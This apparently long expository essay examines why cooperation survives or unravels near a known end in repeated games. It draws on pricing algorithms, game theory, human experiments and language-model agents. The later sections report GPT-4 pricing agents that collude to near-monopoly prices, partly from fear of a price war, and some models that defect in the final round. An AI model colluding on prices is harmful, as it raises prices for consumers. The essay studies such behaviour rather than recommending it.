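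A punishment deters only if it leaves the undercutter worse off. In Calvano's market the undercutter lost 3 to 4 per cent, but in this experiment the rival's response only cancelled the gain. Friedrich and colleagues still attribute the high prices to reward and punishment, because the trained agents always responded to a rival's cut by pricing below the previous level, and responded more strongly near the end. The profit figures support a weaker claim, that a one-period cut in the first half of an episode makes almost no difference to the profit of the seller that tries it. Neither forced cut came in the closing periods, when a rival has the least time to respond.

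Learned strategies can also easily pass a test that considers only one-period price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano's market and then switched learning off. A one-period cut did not raise profits in 92 per cent of the pairs, close to what Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best plan against each rival's fixed policy, which may involve undercutting for many periods, raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues had put the loss from suboptimal play at only 0.2 per cent, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as the gain from changing a single move.

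Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's other tests also count against learned threats. A forced price rise set off the same kind of price war as a forced cut. When they matched the agents with an opponent that played grim trigger and started out cooperative, 77 per cent of the agents undercut it within four periods and so lost its cooperation for good. They conclude that the high prices last because neither agent tries the plans that would earn it more. Their main group trained for a fixed time. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent. The same explanation may hold for the airline agents, whose one-period cuts already broke even.

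### Why the unraveling stops partway

An agent that learns by trial and error can discover that the last period is different only by undercutting its rival in that period and observing the profit. It has to do this often enough to change its estimate before undercutting in the second-to-last period becomes attractive.

The last three rounds of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma show how this works. Suppose that two Q-learning agents see the round number and the previous moves, count all rounds equally and have a learning rate of 0.15. They now cooperate until either one defects, after which both defect for the rest of the game. Earlier in training they always defected, much as the airline agents first learned to compete, and their estimates for defecting date from then. Each figure in the table is a total from that round to the end of the game.

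| Round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting | What defecting would now earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| **9** | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| **10** | 3 | 1 | 5 |

In round ten an agent earns 3 by cooperating and would earn 5 by defecting, but its estimate for defecting is 1, so it defects only when it picks a move at random. The first such trial raises the estimate to 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.6, and the next four raise it to 2.11, 2.54, 2.91 and 3.23. The estimate for defecting is now higher than the estimate for cooperating, so the agent starts to defect in round ten even when it isn't picking at random. Its rival then earns 0 for cooperating there. After seven such games the rival's estimate for cooperating has dropped from 3 to 0.96, below its estimate of 1 for defecting, so it defects too. The first agent switches between the two moves for a few games, and then both defect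 in round ten.

Round ten is now worth 1 to each agent instead of 3, so the estimate for cooperating in round nine falls to 3 + 1 = 4, while defecting there would earn 5 + 1 = 6. An agent that has never tried defecting in round nine still estimates its value at 2, and again needs five trials to raise that estimate above the one for cooperating. If either agent has made those trials, cooperation in round nine collapses as well. Cooperating in round eight is then worth 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, against 7 for defecting, and the process moves back another round. If neither agent has made those trials, the process stops and the agents go on cooperating in rounds one to nine.

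Each step of this process depends on random trials, and the trials run out as exploration fades. Suppose each agent will make, on average, five more random defections in every round before it stops exploring. The chance that at least one of the two agents makes the five defections needed in a given round is about 81 per cent. The chance that this happens in every round is about 12 per cent for a ten-round game and about 1 per cent for a twenty-round game. Longer games are therefore more likely to keep some of their cooperation, which is a second possible reason why longer episodes brought more collusion in the airline market.

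The table only illustrates what the airline agents did, since a neural network also applies what it learns in one period to similar periods. But the DQN agents' exploration faded in the same way, with the share of prices they chose at random falling from 100 per cent to 1.5 per cent over training. In the final 5,000 episodes, an agent would have tried any particular price at random in the last period only about six times. Friedrich and colleagues also think that agents exploring at random are unlikely to discover the full backward-induction argument.

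Work on markets without an end supports this account. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe how, as random choices become rare, Q-learners revisit only the few situations on their usual path, so their estimates for everything else keep their starting values or rest on a few trials. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also traces high prices to incomplete learning, and derives a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge among any number of Q-learning firms with limited experimentation.

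Even the price cut in the last round may not persist. The Q-learners in Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) keep no record of past moves, so they cannot retaliate, and every round is like a last round for them. They still kept returning to cooperation when the payoff from it was high enough.

### Learners that keep exploring

If the unraveling stops because exploration fades, it should be complete among learners that never stop exploring. Theorists have proved this for games in which the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The standard example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue it. Continuing increases the total payoff, but each player would rather stop now than have the other stop at the next turn. By backward induction, the first player stops at once.

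Jehiel and Samet (2000), in *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, studied players who need no knowledge of the game or of each other. Each player values a move at the average payoff it has brought and picks the move with the highest value, except for a small, fixed probability of picking at random. If all the players learn this way and the game has a single backward-induction solution, they eventually play that solution, apart from the random moves. The proof works back from the end of the game. No one moves after the last player, so that player's best move eventually has the highest average, and the player before can then learn the best response to it.

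The random moves are essential. Jehiel and Samet also considered players who never explore and who value each move at the payoff it last brought. Under mild conditions on the payoffs, such players eventually repeat one outcome forever, and with suitable starting values it can be any outcome. Two such players could therefore continue a centipede game to its last turn every time.

*A reinforcement learning process in extensive form games* proves that learning converges to the backward-induction solution under another rule, in which players choose each move with a probability proportional to the total payoff that move has earned so far. Neither proof covers the prisoner's dilemma or the airline market, where both players move at the same time. Jehiel and Samet's theorem also gives no upper bound on how long the learning takes.

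Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, reached the opposite result for learners with less information. In their model, players from two large populations meet at random. Occasionally a player tries every strategy once, each time against a new opponent, and adopts the one that earned the most. If everybody stops at the first turn, nobody has a reason to change, but this state is unstable. Once a few players continue, their number grows, because a player may happen to test a cooperative strategy against a cooperative opponent and a selfish one against a selfish opponent.

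In the stable state, nearly everybody continues until the last few turns. More than 96 per cent of matches reach one of the last five possible endings, and the pattern is practically the same whatever the length of the game. Cooperation weakens slowly as players test each strategy more times. Stopping at once remains unstable as long as players test each strategy fewer times than the game has turns. In a four-turn game, Sandholm and colleagues still found a good deal of cooperation, in cycles, when players tested each strategy 200 times. Play ends at the first turn only when players know exactly how their opponents behave.

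Like the DQN agents, these players stop cooperating only near the end. People may stop earlier with practice. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) finds that, on average, players get closer to the backward-induction solution as they repeat the game.

### The same rival in every episode

The main objection to the airline experiment is that the agents kept playing after its last period. Each pair played the same market 1,000 or 50,000 times, so every departure led to a new sale against the same rival. If a seller could expect its rival to punish a last-period price cut in the next episode, the whole training run would amount to one long game. Repeated-game theory would then allow collusion, and we could learn little from the high prices about behaviour near a known end.

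The agents could not follow such a strategy, because they carried no memory from one episode to the next. When an agent set its first price, it had no record of whether its rival had undercut it at the end of the previous episode. Each agent also learned to maximise its profit only up to departure, so losses in later episodes did not count against a late price cut.

But the agents' networks did change between episodes. If one agent started to cut prices late in an episode, the other's estimates adjusted, and it behaved differently in later episodes. Over thousands of episodes, two agents can therefore adapt to each other without remembering any particular one. The agents that charged high prices from the first period must have learned to do this in earlier episodes. Friedrich and colleagues also found that PPO agents that learned from many episodes in parallel competed from beginning to end,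 probably because the extra noise kept them from learning how the rival behaved.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured how much such habits depend on the partner. With learning switched off, they paired agents from separate training runs with identical settings. On an index that runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 for the original pairs to 0.13 for the new ones. Their market had no known end, but the airline agents also trained with one partner throughout, so their cooperation may be just as fragile.

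The objection is therefore partly right. The repeated episodes did not give the airline agents a threat that could deter a late price cut, but they did give them a lot of practice with one rival. The experiment is still an exception to the prediction that cooperation unravels all the way back to the first period, for two sellers that have adapted to each other over thousands of departures.

Reshuffling the sellers after every episode would show how much the collusion depends on this practice. *SODE* (2026) uses a similar design for language models. Five agents play ten-round matches against each other without learning who their partner is, and the study tracks whether the first defection comes earlier from one episode to the next. Reshuffling removed most of the cooperation among Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners, so it might well reduce collusion in the airline market too.

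### A contest that ends only once

The DQN agents learned to cut their prices before departure because they had experienced thousands of departures. In a contest that ends only once, a learning agent reaches the last round with no experience of last rounds. Its estimate of the payoff from defecting comes from earlier rounds, in which the rival had time to retaliate, so it may well cooperate to the end. This wouldn't be strong evidence against unraveling, since the agent would have cooperated only because it couldn't tell the last round from the others.

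A single contest may also be too short for the agents to learn to cooperate. Even PPO, the faster method, took 1,000 episodes of 20 periods, and DQN took a million periods in all. An agent could train in simulated contests beforehand, but it would then meet a rival it had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired their trained agents with new partners and let them go on learning, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent and recovered only partly over tens of thousands of further periods, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

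A player who can reason from the rules can see the advantage of a late defection without having experienced past endings. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language model that cooperated for two rounds of a three-round prisoner's dilemma and defected in the third, explaining that there were no future rounds to consider. The governments and companies in an AI race can reason in the same way, even though the race may end only once. Learning algorithms often fail to discover the advantage of a late defection, but that is no reason to think that these players would overlook it.

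## Why cooperation can outlast a known end

People who can see the advantage of a late defection still cooperate for most of the game. The two colleagues of Flood and Dresher often cooperated in 1950, and so have many participants in later experiments. Theorists explain this by relaxing different assumptions of the unraveling argument. Their explanations don't depend on algorithms, but each holds only under certain conditions, and several are weaker for shorter games.

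### Doubt about the rival

Backward induction assumes that each player is certain of the other's rationality. Suppose instead that a player faces a rival who plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. The game lasts n rounds, and she compares two plans. She can defect throughout, or she can cooperate until the rival defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on.

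Against grim trigger, the cooperative plan earns 3 in each of the first n − 1 rounds and 5 in the last. Constant defection earns 5 once and 1 in each of the other n − 1 rounds, so the cooperative plan is ahead by 2(n − 1) points. Against a rival who always defects, it earns 0 instead of 1 in the first round and is behind by 1 point. On average the cooperative plan does better when

p × 2(n − 1) > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(2n − 1).

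The threshold is 1/3 (33 per cent) for two rounds and 1/19 (5.3 per cent) for ten. In a ten-round game, a slight suspicion that the rival is a conditional cooperator is therefore enough to make nine rounds of cooperation worthwhile.

This calculation compares two plans against fixed types of rival and is not the full equilibrium. A rational rival would have a reason to imitate a grim-trigger player, and each side would want to defect just before the other. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson address this harder problem in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that her rival can only play tit-for-tat. A rational rival then has a reputation to protect, because a single move that tit-for-tat would not make proves him rational, and both players then defect to the end. While many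 rounds remain, he would lose more from this than he would gain from one defection, so he copies tit-for-tat exactly.

Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects cannot exceed a limit that depends on the payoffs and the initial doubt but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a doubt of 5 per cent, neither player defects while more than 123 rounds remain, provided they play an equilibrium and no other equilibrium would be better for both. They would therefore cooperate for at least the first 877 rounds of a thousand-round game. The limit does not guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round game, but it is loose. For one set of payoffs, it allows defection in the last ten rounds even when the rival is certain to play tit-for-tat, although defection would then make sense only in the last round.

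The doubt can be very indirect. Suppose the rival is rational and the player knows it, but the rival isn't sure that she knows. He keeps imitating a tit-for-tat player, hoping to deceive her, and she plays along because she benefits too.

But only some kinds of doubt about players' preferences can sustain cooperation. Suppose one player might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, while both know that the other has the usual payoffs. The other player will defect in the last round, and someone who prefers mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate alone. Both therefore defect in the last round, and backward induction rules out cooperation in every earlier round. If both players might have this preference, cooperation until the last few rounds becomes an equilibrium, though constant defection remains one too.

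In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the reputation model by giving some players a known chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat. According to Embrey and colleagues, cooperation was generally highest when that chance was 50 per cent, lower when it was 0.1 per cent or there was no computer, and lowest among people who met a new opponent every round. Andreoni and Miller judged that the model predicted behaviour well.

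Later experiments fit the reputation explanation less well. In an experiment by Cox and co-authors, summarised by Embrey and colleagues, players moved in turn, and the first mover saw how the second had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have removed the doubt on which reputation depends, but people cooperated more. Hauk, in *Discriminating to Learn to Discriminate*, had people play several finite games at once and rejected fixed player types because her subjects kept searching for a better strategy.

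### Settling for nearly the best

In Roy Radner's (1980) model, players are rational but content with a plan that earns nearly as much as the best one. Against grim trigger, cooperating in all n rounds earns 3n points. The best plan is to defect only in the last round, which earns 3n + 2. The gain is 2 points in total, or 2/n a round, which is 0.2 in a ten-round game and 0.02 in a hundred-round game. Two players who ignore differences that small can both cooperate to the end.

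The loss from cooperating in the last round is small only relative to the payoff from the whole game. A player who reconsiders when she reaches that round gives up 2 of the 5 remaining points if she cooperates. Near-optimal play therefore explains cooperation in the last round only among players who choose a plan in advance or judge themselves by their average payoff.

The same reasoning predicts more cooperation when players can react faster, because a defector then has less time to profit before the other responds. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested this with games that lasted 60 seconds and paid continuously. When players could change their move at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent in most cases, but it was less than half that when the minute was divided into eight rounds. Cooperation rose almost in proportion as the rounds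 became shorter, and with one-second rounds it came close to the continuous level. Every version lasted 60 seconds, so a known end reduces cooperation less when players can respond to each other many times before it.

### Players who cannot count the rounds

To defect only in the last round, a player must know which round it is. Abraham Neyman (1985) considered players who have to act through a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's next move and which state it enters after each possible move by the rival. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

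Against a rival who keeps cooperating, a machine that cooperates nine times and defects in round ten needs ten states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat its earlier moves and never defect. A nine-state machine that defects at all must therefore do so by round nine. Against grim trigger, defecting in round nine earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30 points, the same as ten rounds of cooperation, and defecting earlier earns less. Two grim-trigger machines are therefore in equilibrium if neither player can use more than nine states, even though both players know the length of the game.

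Neyman also showed that nearly full cooperation is possible in long games when the machines have more states than there are rounds, as long as they don't have too many more. This limit on states suits long games and simple programs, but it applies poorly to people in a ten-round game, who can easily keep track of the rounds.

### An end that is not common knowledge

Neyman returned to the problem in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), this time with players who can count the rounds perfectly. He proved that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

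In a simpler case than his, an organiser draws the length of the game in advance, with a 0.9 chance of another round after each one. She then privately tells each player two consecutive numbers, one of which is the true length. If the length is ten, Ann hears "ten or eleven" and Ben hears "nine or ten". If it is eleven, Ann hears the same but Ben hears "eleven or twelve". Both players understand this arrangement and play grim trigger until they know that a round is the last, when they defect.

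When round ten begins, Ann thinks there is a 10/19 chance that it is the last. If it is, Ben knows and defects, so she would earn 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. There is a 9/19 chance of an eleventh round. In that case Ben cooperates in round ten, and again in round eleven if Ann cooperated in round ten. She would then earn 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating now and defecting in round eleven, or 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting now. On average she earns 3.79 by cooperating and 3.37 by defecting, so she cooperates even though the round is more likely than not to be the last. Ben makes the same calculation in round nine. Each would also lose points by defecting earlier, so both cooperate for nine rounds although each knows the length to within one round.

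The example needs a length with no upper limit, since a limit known to both players would let the induction start.

### A second equilibrium in the one-round game

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna (1985) kept the known end but studied games whose one-round version has more than one equilibrium. Players can then choose the last round's equilibrium based on what happened earlier, as a reward or a punishment.

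Suppose the players of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma have a third move, breaking off relations. If both break off, each loses 2 points, and if only one does, each loses 3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but so is breaking off together, because a player who doesn't break off when the other does loses 3 points instead of 2. The players can now agree to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, but to break off in the tenth if anyone defected earlier. A player who defects in round nine gains 2 points, then loses 2 in round ten instead of earning 1, so she ends up 1 point worse off. Defecting sooner leaves her even worse off. Benoît and Krishna showed that in long games of this kind, under fairly mild conditions on the payoffs, equilibria can support nearly any outcome that leaves both players better off than they could make themselves alone.

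The equilibrium concept does not account for a weakness in the threat to break off. After a defection in round nine, both players would rather defect in round ten than break off, so both would gain by abandoning their agreement to do so.

### Experiments with a known end

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) studied what happens when people play the same finite game many times. They had 35 students play 25 games of ten rounds each, changing opponents after every game. As in the pricing studies, the students chose between a high price and a low price. If both chose the high price, each earned 60 pfennigs, and if both chose the low price, each earned 10. If only one chose the low price, that student earned 145 and the other lost 50.

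Most students needed about a dozen games to learn to cooperate. In the last five games, 96 per cent of the pairs cooperated for at least four rounds, until one or both defected, and neither cooperated again. Selten and Stoecker also worked out the round in which each student meant to defect first. The average fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, using round 11 for students who did not mean to defect. It fell in all six groups of players, but by the end it was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another. Three students never meant to defect, on principle.

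Selten and Stoecker argue that the order in which their students learned counts against the reputation model. The model predicts that players will cooperate and then defect near the end even in their first game, but the students had to learn to cooperate before they discovered the advantage of defecting late.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the effect of a known end from the effect of length. In the experiment, 390 students played prisoner's dilemmas that had either a fixed number of rounds or a random end decided by a four-sided die. Games with exactly four rounds and games with a 3/4 chance of another round have the same expected length. The table shows the percentage of players who cooperated, excluding the first three games, in which most of the learning took place.

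| Round | Four rounds, known end | 3/4 chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 34.6 | 46.2 |
| **2** | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| **3** | 19.0 | 38.8 |
| **4** | 10.6 | 34.6 |

In the last round of games fixed at four rounds, players cooperated about 10 per cent of the time, as rarely as in single-round games. With practice, they cooperated less in the games with a known end, but not in those with a random end.

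Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace (2012) also compared ways of ending a prisoner's dilemma. They found more cooperation in longer games, but no significant difference in average cooperation between games with a known end and games with a random one. Even when averages over the whole game are similar, there can still be a difference in the final rounds, where the gap Dal Bó found was widest.

Embrey and colleagues asked why longer games bring more cooperation. One possible answer is that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. Another is that a longer game makes cooperation more valuable without making it riskier, since a conditional cooperator can lose to a constant defector only once. To tell these explanations apart, they used a threshold much like the 1/(2n − 1) above. It is the probability of meeting a grim-trigger player at which grim trigger and constant defection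 earn the same. Because grim trigger cooperates even in the last round, the threshold is slightly higher, 1/(2n − 3) with the payoffs used here.

The participants played games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made defection either moderately or strongly tempting. Each played up to 30 games against changing opponents. The experimenters chose the payoffs so that two of the four versions, one of each length, had the same threshold. The cooperation figures are percentages, first for games 1 to 15 and then for games 16 to 30.

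| Version | Threshold | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate temptation, 8 rounds** | 19% | 80, then 88 | 9, then 3 |
| **Moderate temptation, 4 rounds** | 41% | 49, then 45 | 10, then 4 |
| **Strong temptation, 8 rounds** | 41% | 49, then 57 | 8, then 4 |
| **Strong temptation, 4 rounds** | 100% | 29, then 20 | 4, then 3 |

First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two versions with a 41 per cent threshold, although one game was twice as long as the other. People responded to the value of cooperation and apparently not to the number of steps in the induction. They also seem to anticipate the end. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their opponents to do. The answers were generally accurate and differed between games with a fixed end and games with a random one.

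### Why unraveling is slow

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether practice makes people defect sooner. Selten and Stoecker found that it did, and Andreoni and Miller found the opposite. Embrey and colleagues reconciled the two results by separating two kinds of learning. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, they learn to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect for good, which removes many early defections and makes cooperation look stronger. But among pairs that had cooperated in the first round, defection gradually came earlier as players gained experience. In the eight-round game with moderate temptation, the most common round for the first defection, excluding round one, moved earlier by about one round every ten games.

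The payoffs help explain the pace. Suppose the rival in a ten-round game will first defect in round eight. The player's total payoff then depends on when she first defects.

| Her first defection | Her total |
|---|---|
| **Round 5** | 22 |
| **Round 6** | 24 |
| **Round 7** | 26 |
| **Round 8** | 24 |
| **Round 9 or later** | 23 |

A player's best plan is to defect one round before her rival, but this earns her only 2 points more than defecting in the same round, and she loses 2 points for each additional round earlier she defects. If the rival defects first, she learns that she waited too long, but if she defects first, she never finds out how long he would have kept cooperating.

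In Selten and Stoecker's learning model, a player whose opponent defected first may plan to defect one round earlier next time. She may do the same if both defected together, though usually with a lower probability. If she defected first, she may wait one round longer. Students shifted in a direction that the model ruled out in only 21 of 585 cases.

In a small group of players, the model always ends in constant defection, though this may take a very long time. In a very large population, the outcome depends sharply on how likely players are to change the round in which they plan to defect. Selten and Stoecker simulated players who chose an earlier round 10 per cent of the time after a tie and a later round 40 per cent of the time after defecting first. When players chose an earlier round 26.4 per cent of the time after an opponent had defected first, nearly all first defections settled in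 the last three rounds, but at 26.5 per cent they settled in the first three. Selten and Stoecker warned that even the small-group result might not hold if the model were slightly wrong, so they did not claim to know whether their students would eventually have stopped cooperating.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a different learning model to each of their participants and simulated 1,000 games. Cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent in three versions of the game. In the eight-round version with moderate temptation, it was still falling slowly after 1,000 games but had not disappeared. The difference came mostly from the payoffs. When the simulated players from that version faced strong temptation instead, their cooperation fell below 10 per cent within 50 games.

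In the longest experiment they summarise, by Mao and co-authors, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. At first, players began defecting in earlier rounds, but partial cooperation mostly stabilised after a week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a lot of money. So when the payoffs favour cooperation, it need not unravel back to the first round, even after long practice.

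### Which explanations fit learning algorithms

The reputation model does not explain collusion by the pricing algorithms, because they form no beliefs about their rivals. Limited memory and an uncertain end do not explain it either. Calvano's agents cannot count periods, but their market has no last period, and the airline agents colluded even though they could see the date.

Near-optimal play is consistent with part of the evidence, because a one-period price cut hardly changed the airline agents' profits. But the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested passed up large gains from longer plans, so they must have failed to find better strategies rather than settled for nearly optimal ones.

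The pricing algorithms most closely match the slow learning that Selten and Stoecker described in people, who learn each step of the unraveling from separate experience. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found the same pattern in simulations of evolution. Defectors eventually exploited cooperators until cooperation disappeared, but the process could appear to settle down for long stretches in which partial cooperation flourished. In the pricing algorithms, the process can also stop permanently once exploration fades.

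Unlike the algorithms, people can try to anticipate when an opponent will defect. Kagel and McGee, whose study Embrey and colleagues also summarise, had teams of two play the game and recorded their discussions. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so they could defect one round sooner, and they defected earlier than individuals did. They did not consider that their opponents might be reasoning the same way, which helps to explain why their cooperation didn't collapse altogether.

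### What happens when the game gets shorter

Both the reputation threshold and the gain from a last-round defection grow as rounds are lost.

| Rounds | Chance of a grim-trigger rival needed | Gain per round from defecting last |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| **20** | 2.6% | 0.1 |
| **10** | 5.3% | 0.2 |
| **4** | 14% | 0.5 |
| **2** | 33% | 1 |

These figures apply to a game that is short from the start, but the reputation threshold also rises as a long game nears its end. Suppose a player has cooperated with her rival for years and now fears that he will start to defect at once unless he is a true grim-trigger player. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he is one, she should still cooperate with ten rounds left, but not with four. His past cooperation is only weak evidence that he is one, because a rational rival protecting his reputation would have cooperated too.

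Limited memory stops helping to sustain cooperation once the game is short enough for the players to count its rounds. A machine with nine states can time a defection for the last round of a nine-round game, but not for the last round of a ten-round game.

A shorter game does less to weaken the other two explanations. Ann and Ben's cooperation depends on how uncertain each is about what the other knows and on the chance of another round, which must be above 3/4, rather than on the length of the game. It would therefore survive in a game that happened to be short, but not if both knew that the chance of continuing had fallen to one half. The threat to break off relations works even with two rounds left, because a player who defects in the first gains 2 points but loses 3 in the second. This threat requires the last round to have an outcome that is worse than mutual defection but that neither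 player would abandon unilaterally.

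## Whether language models that reason in words defect

Learning agents discover the advantage of a late defection by accident, if at all. A language model, a program trained to produce text, could find it by reading the rules and writing out what each move would bring before choosing. Such a model is a reasoning agent, meaning that it works out its move from a description of the game rather than through long trial and error in playing it. Backward induction is a standard textbook argument, so one might expect reasoning agents to defect near a known end, or even from the first round.

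The evidence depends heavily on what the researchers told the models about when the game would end. They told the models nothing about this in the pricing experiments, but in most of the social dilemma experiments they gave either the exact number of rounds or the probability of another round.

### Two sellers run by GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into Calvano's market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each seller uses its own copy of GPT-4 instead of a Q-learning table. Because a language model, unlike a Q-learner, may react to the size of a number, the researchers varied the currency unit between runs and scaled up the quantities, so that an agent would see 80.4 units sold instead of 0.804.

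In each period an agent received its production cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written one period earlier. The model keeps no memory between calls, so these notes are its only way of carrying a plan forward. The agent then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. Nobody told the agents how demand worked or that their rival was a computer, and they could communicate only through their prices.

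Fish and colleagues instructed each agent to "maximize the user's profit in the long run", then added one of two sets of further instructions. The profit version warned against anything that would undermine profitability. The undercutting version encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned collusion, retaliation or a last period.

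Each version ran 21 times for 300 periods, with prices averaged over the last 50. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the profit version, in some runs above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Calvano's agents needed hundreds of thousands of periods to converge.

When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit version whether pricing below a competitor typically increases sales, the agents consistently answered yes. Both groups therefore had this information about demand, and the undercutting version lowered prices only by changing how much weight the agents gave it.

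Fish and colleagues report that their findings also held in a later test of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, a much more capable model that reasons at length before it answers. The findings also hold in auctions and when the agents are told to discount the future. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which builds on the experiment, Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiments on this kind of collusion by language models.

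### What the sellers wrote about price wars

The agents' notes give evidence about the mechanism that a Q-learning table cannot. Fish and colleagues split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents given the profit version of the prompt, and those agents also charged higher prices.

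To test whether what an agent writes in its plans affects its prices, the researchers chose three sentences, such as a warning that drastic price drops risk a price war that erodes profits. They went back to each of periods 2 to 13 in every run, replaced one agent's plans with one of the three sentences, erased its other notes and let it set its price again. With 3 sentences, 42 runs, 2 agents and 12 periods, this made 3,024 restarts. The agents set substantially higher prices with the implanted sentence than without it. Implanting notes about undercutting lowered prices.

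This shows that the notes influence the price. It is weaker evidence about why the agents charged so much in the ordinary runs, where only about one sentence in 370 mentions a price war. But the agents may well have expressed the same concern in other words, and their prices are consistent with it. After a rival cut its price, agents on average lowered their own for several periods, though the reaction faded. This pattern was stronger with the profit version. Fish and colleagues call fear of a price war a contributing factor, which seems right.

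Explicit reasoning does not by itself make a language model defect. In a market with no known end, an agent that thinks ahead has a reason to keep prices high. Something similar may be true of people. Fish and colleagues cite a study of managers by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which those with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting and overestimated how much it would earn.

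The same reasoning shows why these results are not a counterexample to unraveling. Fear of a price war gives an agent a reason not to cut its price only while there is time left for a war. The prompts never mentioned an end, so high prices are compatible with equilibrium, as cooperation was in the corrected fifteen-round experiment. The result with discounting doesn't change this, because sellers in Calvano's market can discount the future quite heavily and still have a reason to collude.

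### Ten rounds with the length announced

In the largest experiment with a known end, Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, ten of which test cooperation. Four of the ten are prisoner's dilemmas, one with the payoffs used here and three in which the reward for defecting on a cooperator is 4, 6 or 7. The others include games in which several players contribute to a common pot or draw on a shared resource. The prompt gave the total number of rounds, the current round number and all earlier moves, and labelled the options with neutral letters so that no word like "cooperate" would suggest the answer.

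The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in selected rounds. The percentages are pooled across the cooperation games, so they do not describe the 5-3-1-0 game alone.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100 | 79 | 56 | 57 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100 | 76 | 59 | 59 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100 | 74 | 61 | 32 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87 | 66 | 54 | 0 |
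| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 63 | 41 | 30 | 0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 90 | 57 | 47 | 2 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely in round ten, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, stopped almost entirely. The Gemini 3 models often used words such as "trust" and "reputation" in their explanations through round nine, then switched to words about strategy and defection in round ten.

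OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, as the full unraveling argument predicts, and its explanations use "equilibrium" and "optimal" far more often than those of Claude Opus 4.6. Against many opponents, this strategy earns fewer points than cooperating at first would. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a player who always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points over ten rounds, while one who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32.

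Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 show no last-round effect. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, but it was probably playing much as it had before. Over the whole game it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after an opponent had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. If it kept to those rates in round ten, the 57 per cent means that about six in ten opponents had cooperated in round nine.

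Why these models ignore the end is less clear. Affonso suggests that they value cooperation in itself, since their explanations refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, or that they may not apply backward induction to such decisions. Inability to do so seems less likely, because scores on games that test step-by-step reasoning differed far less between models than cooperation did, and a model that can solve those games should be able to work out that nobody can punish it after round ten.

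### Scripted opponents

The nine larger models in Affonso's experiment, which include all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection rather than each other. Each model played each combination of game and strategy once. This limits what we can infer about unraveling from their results.

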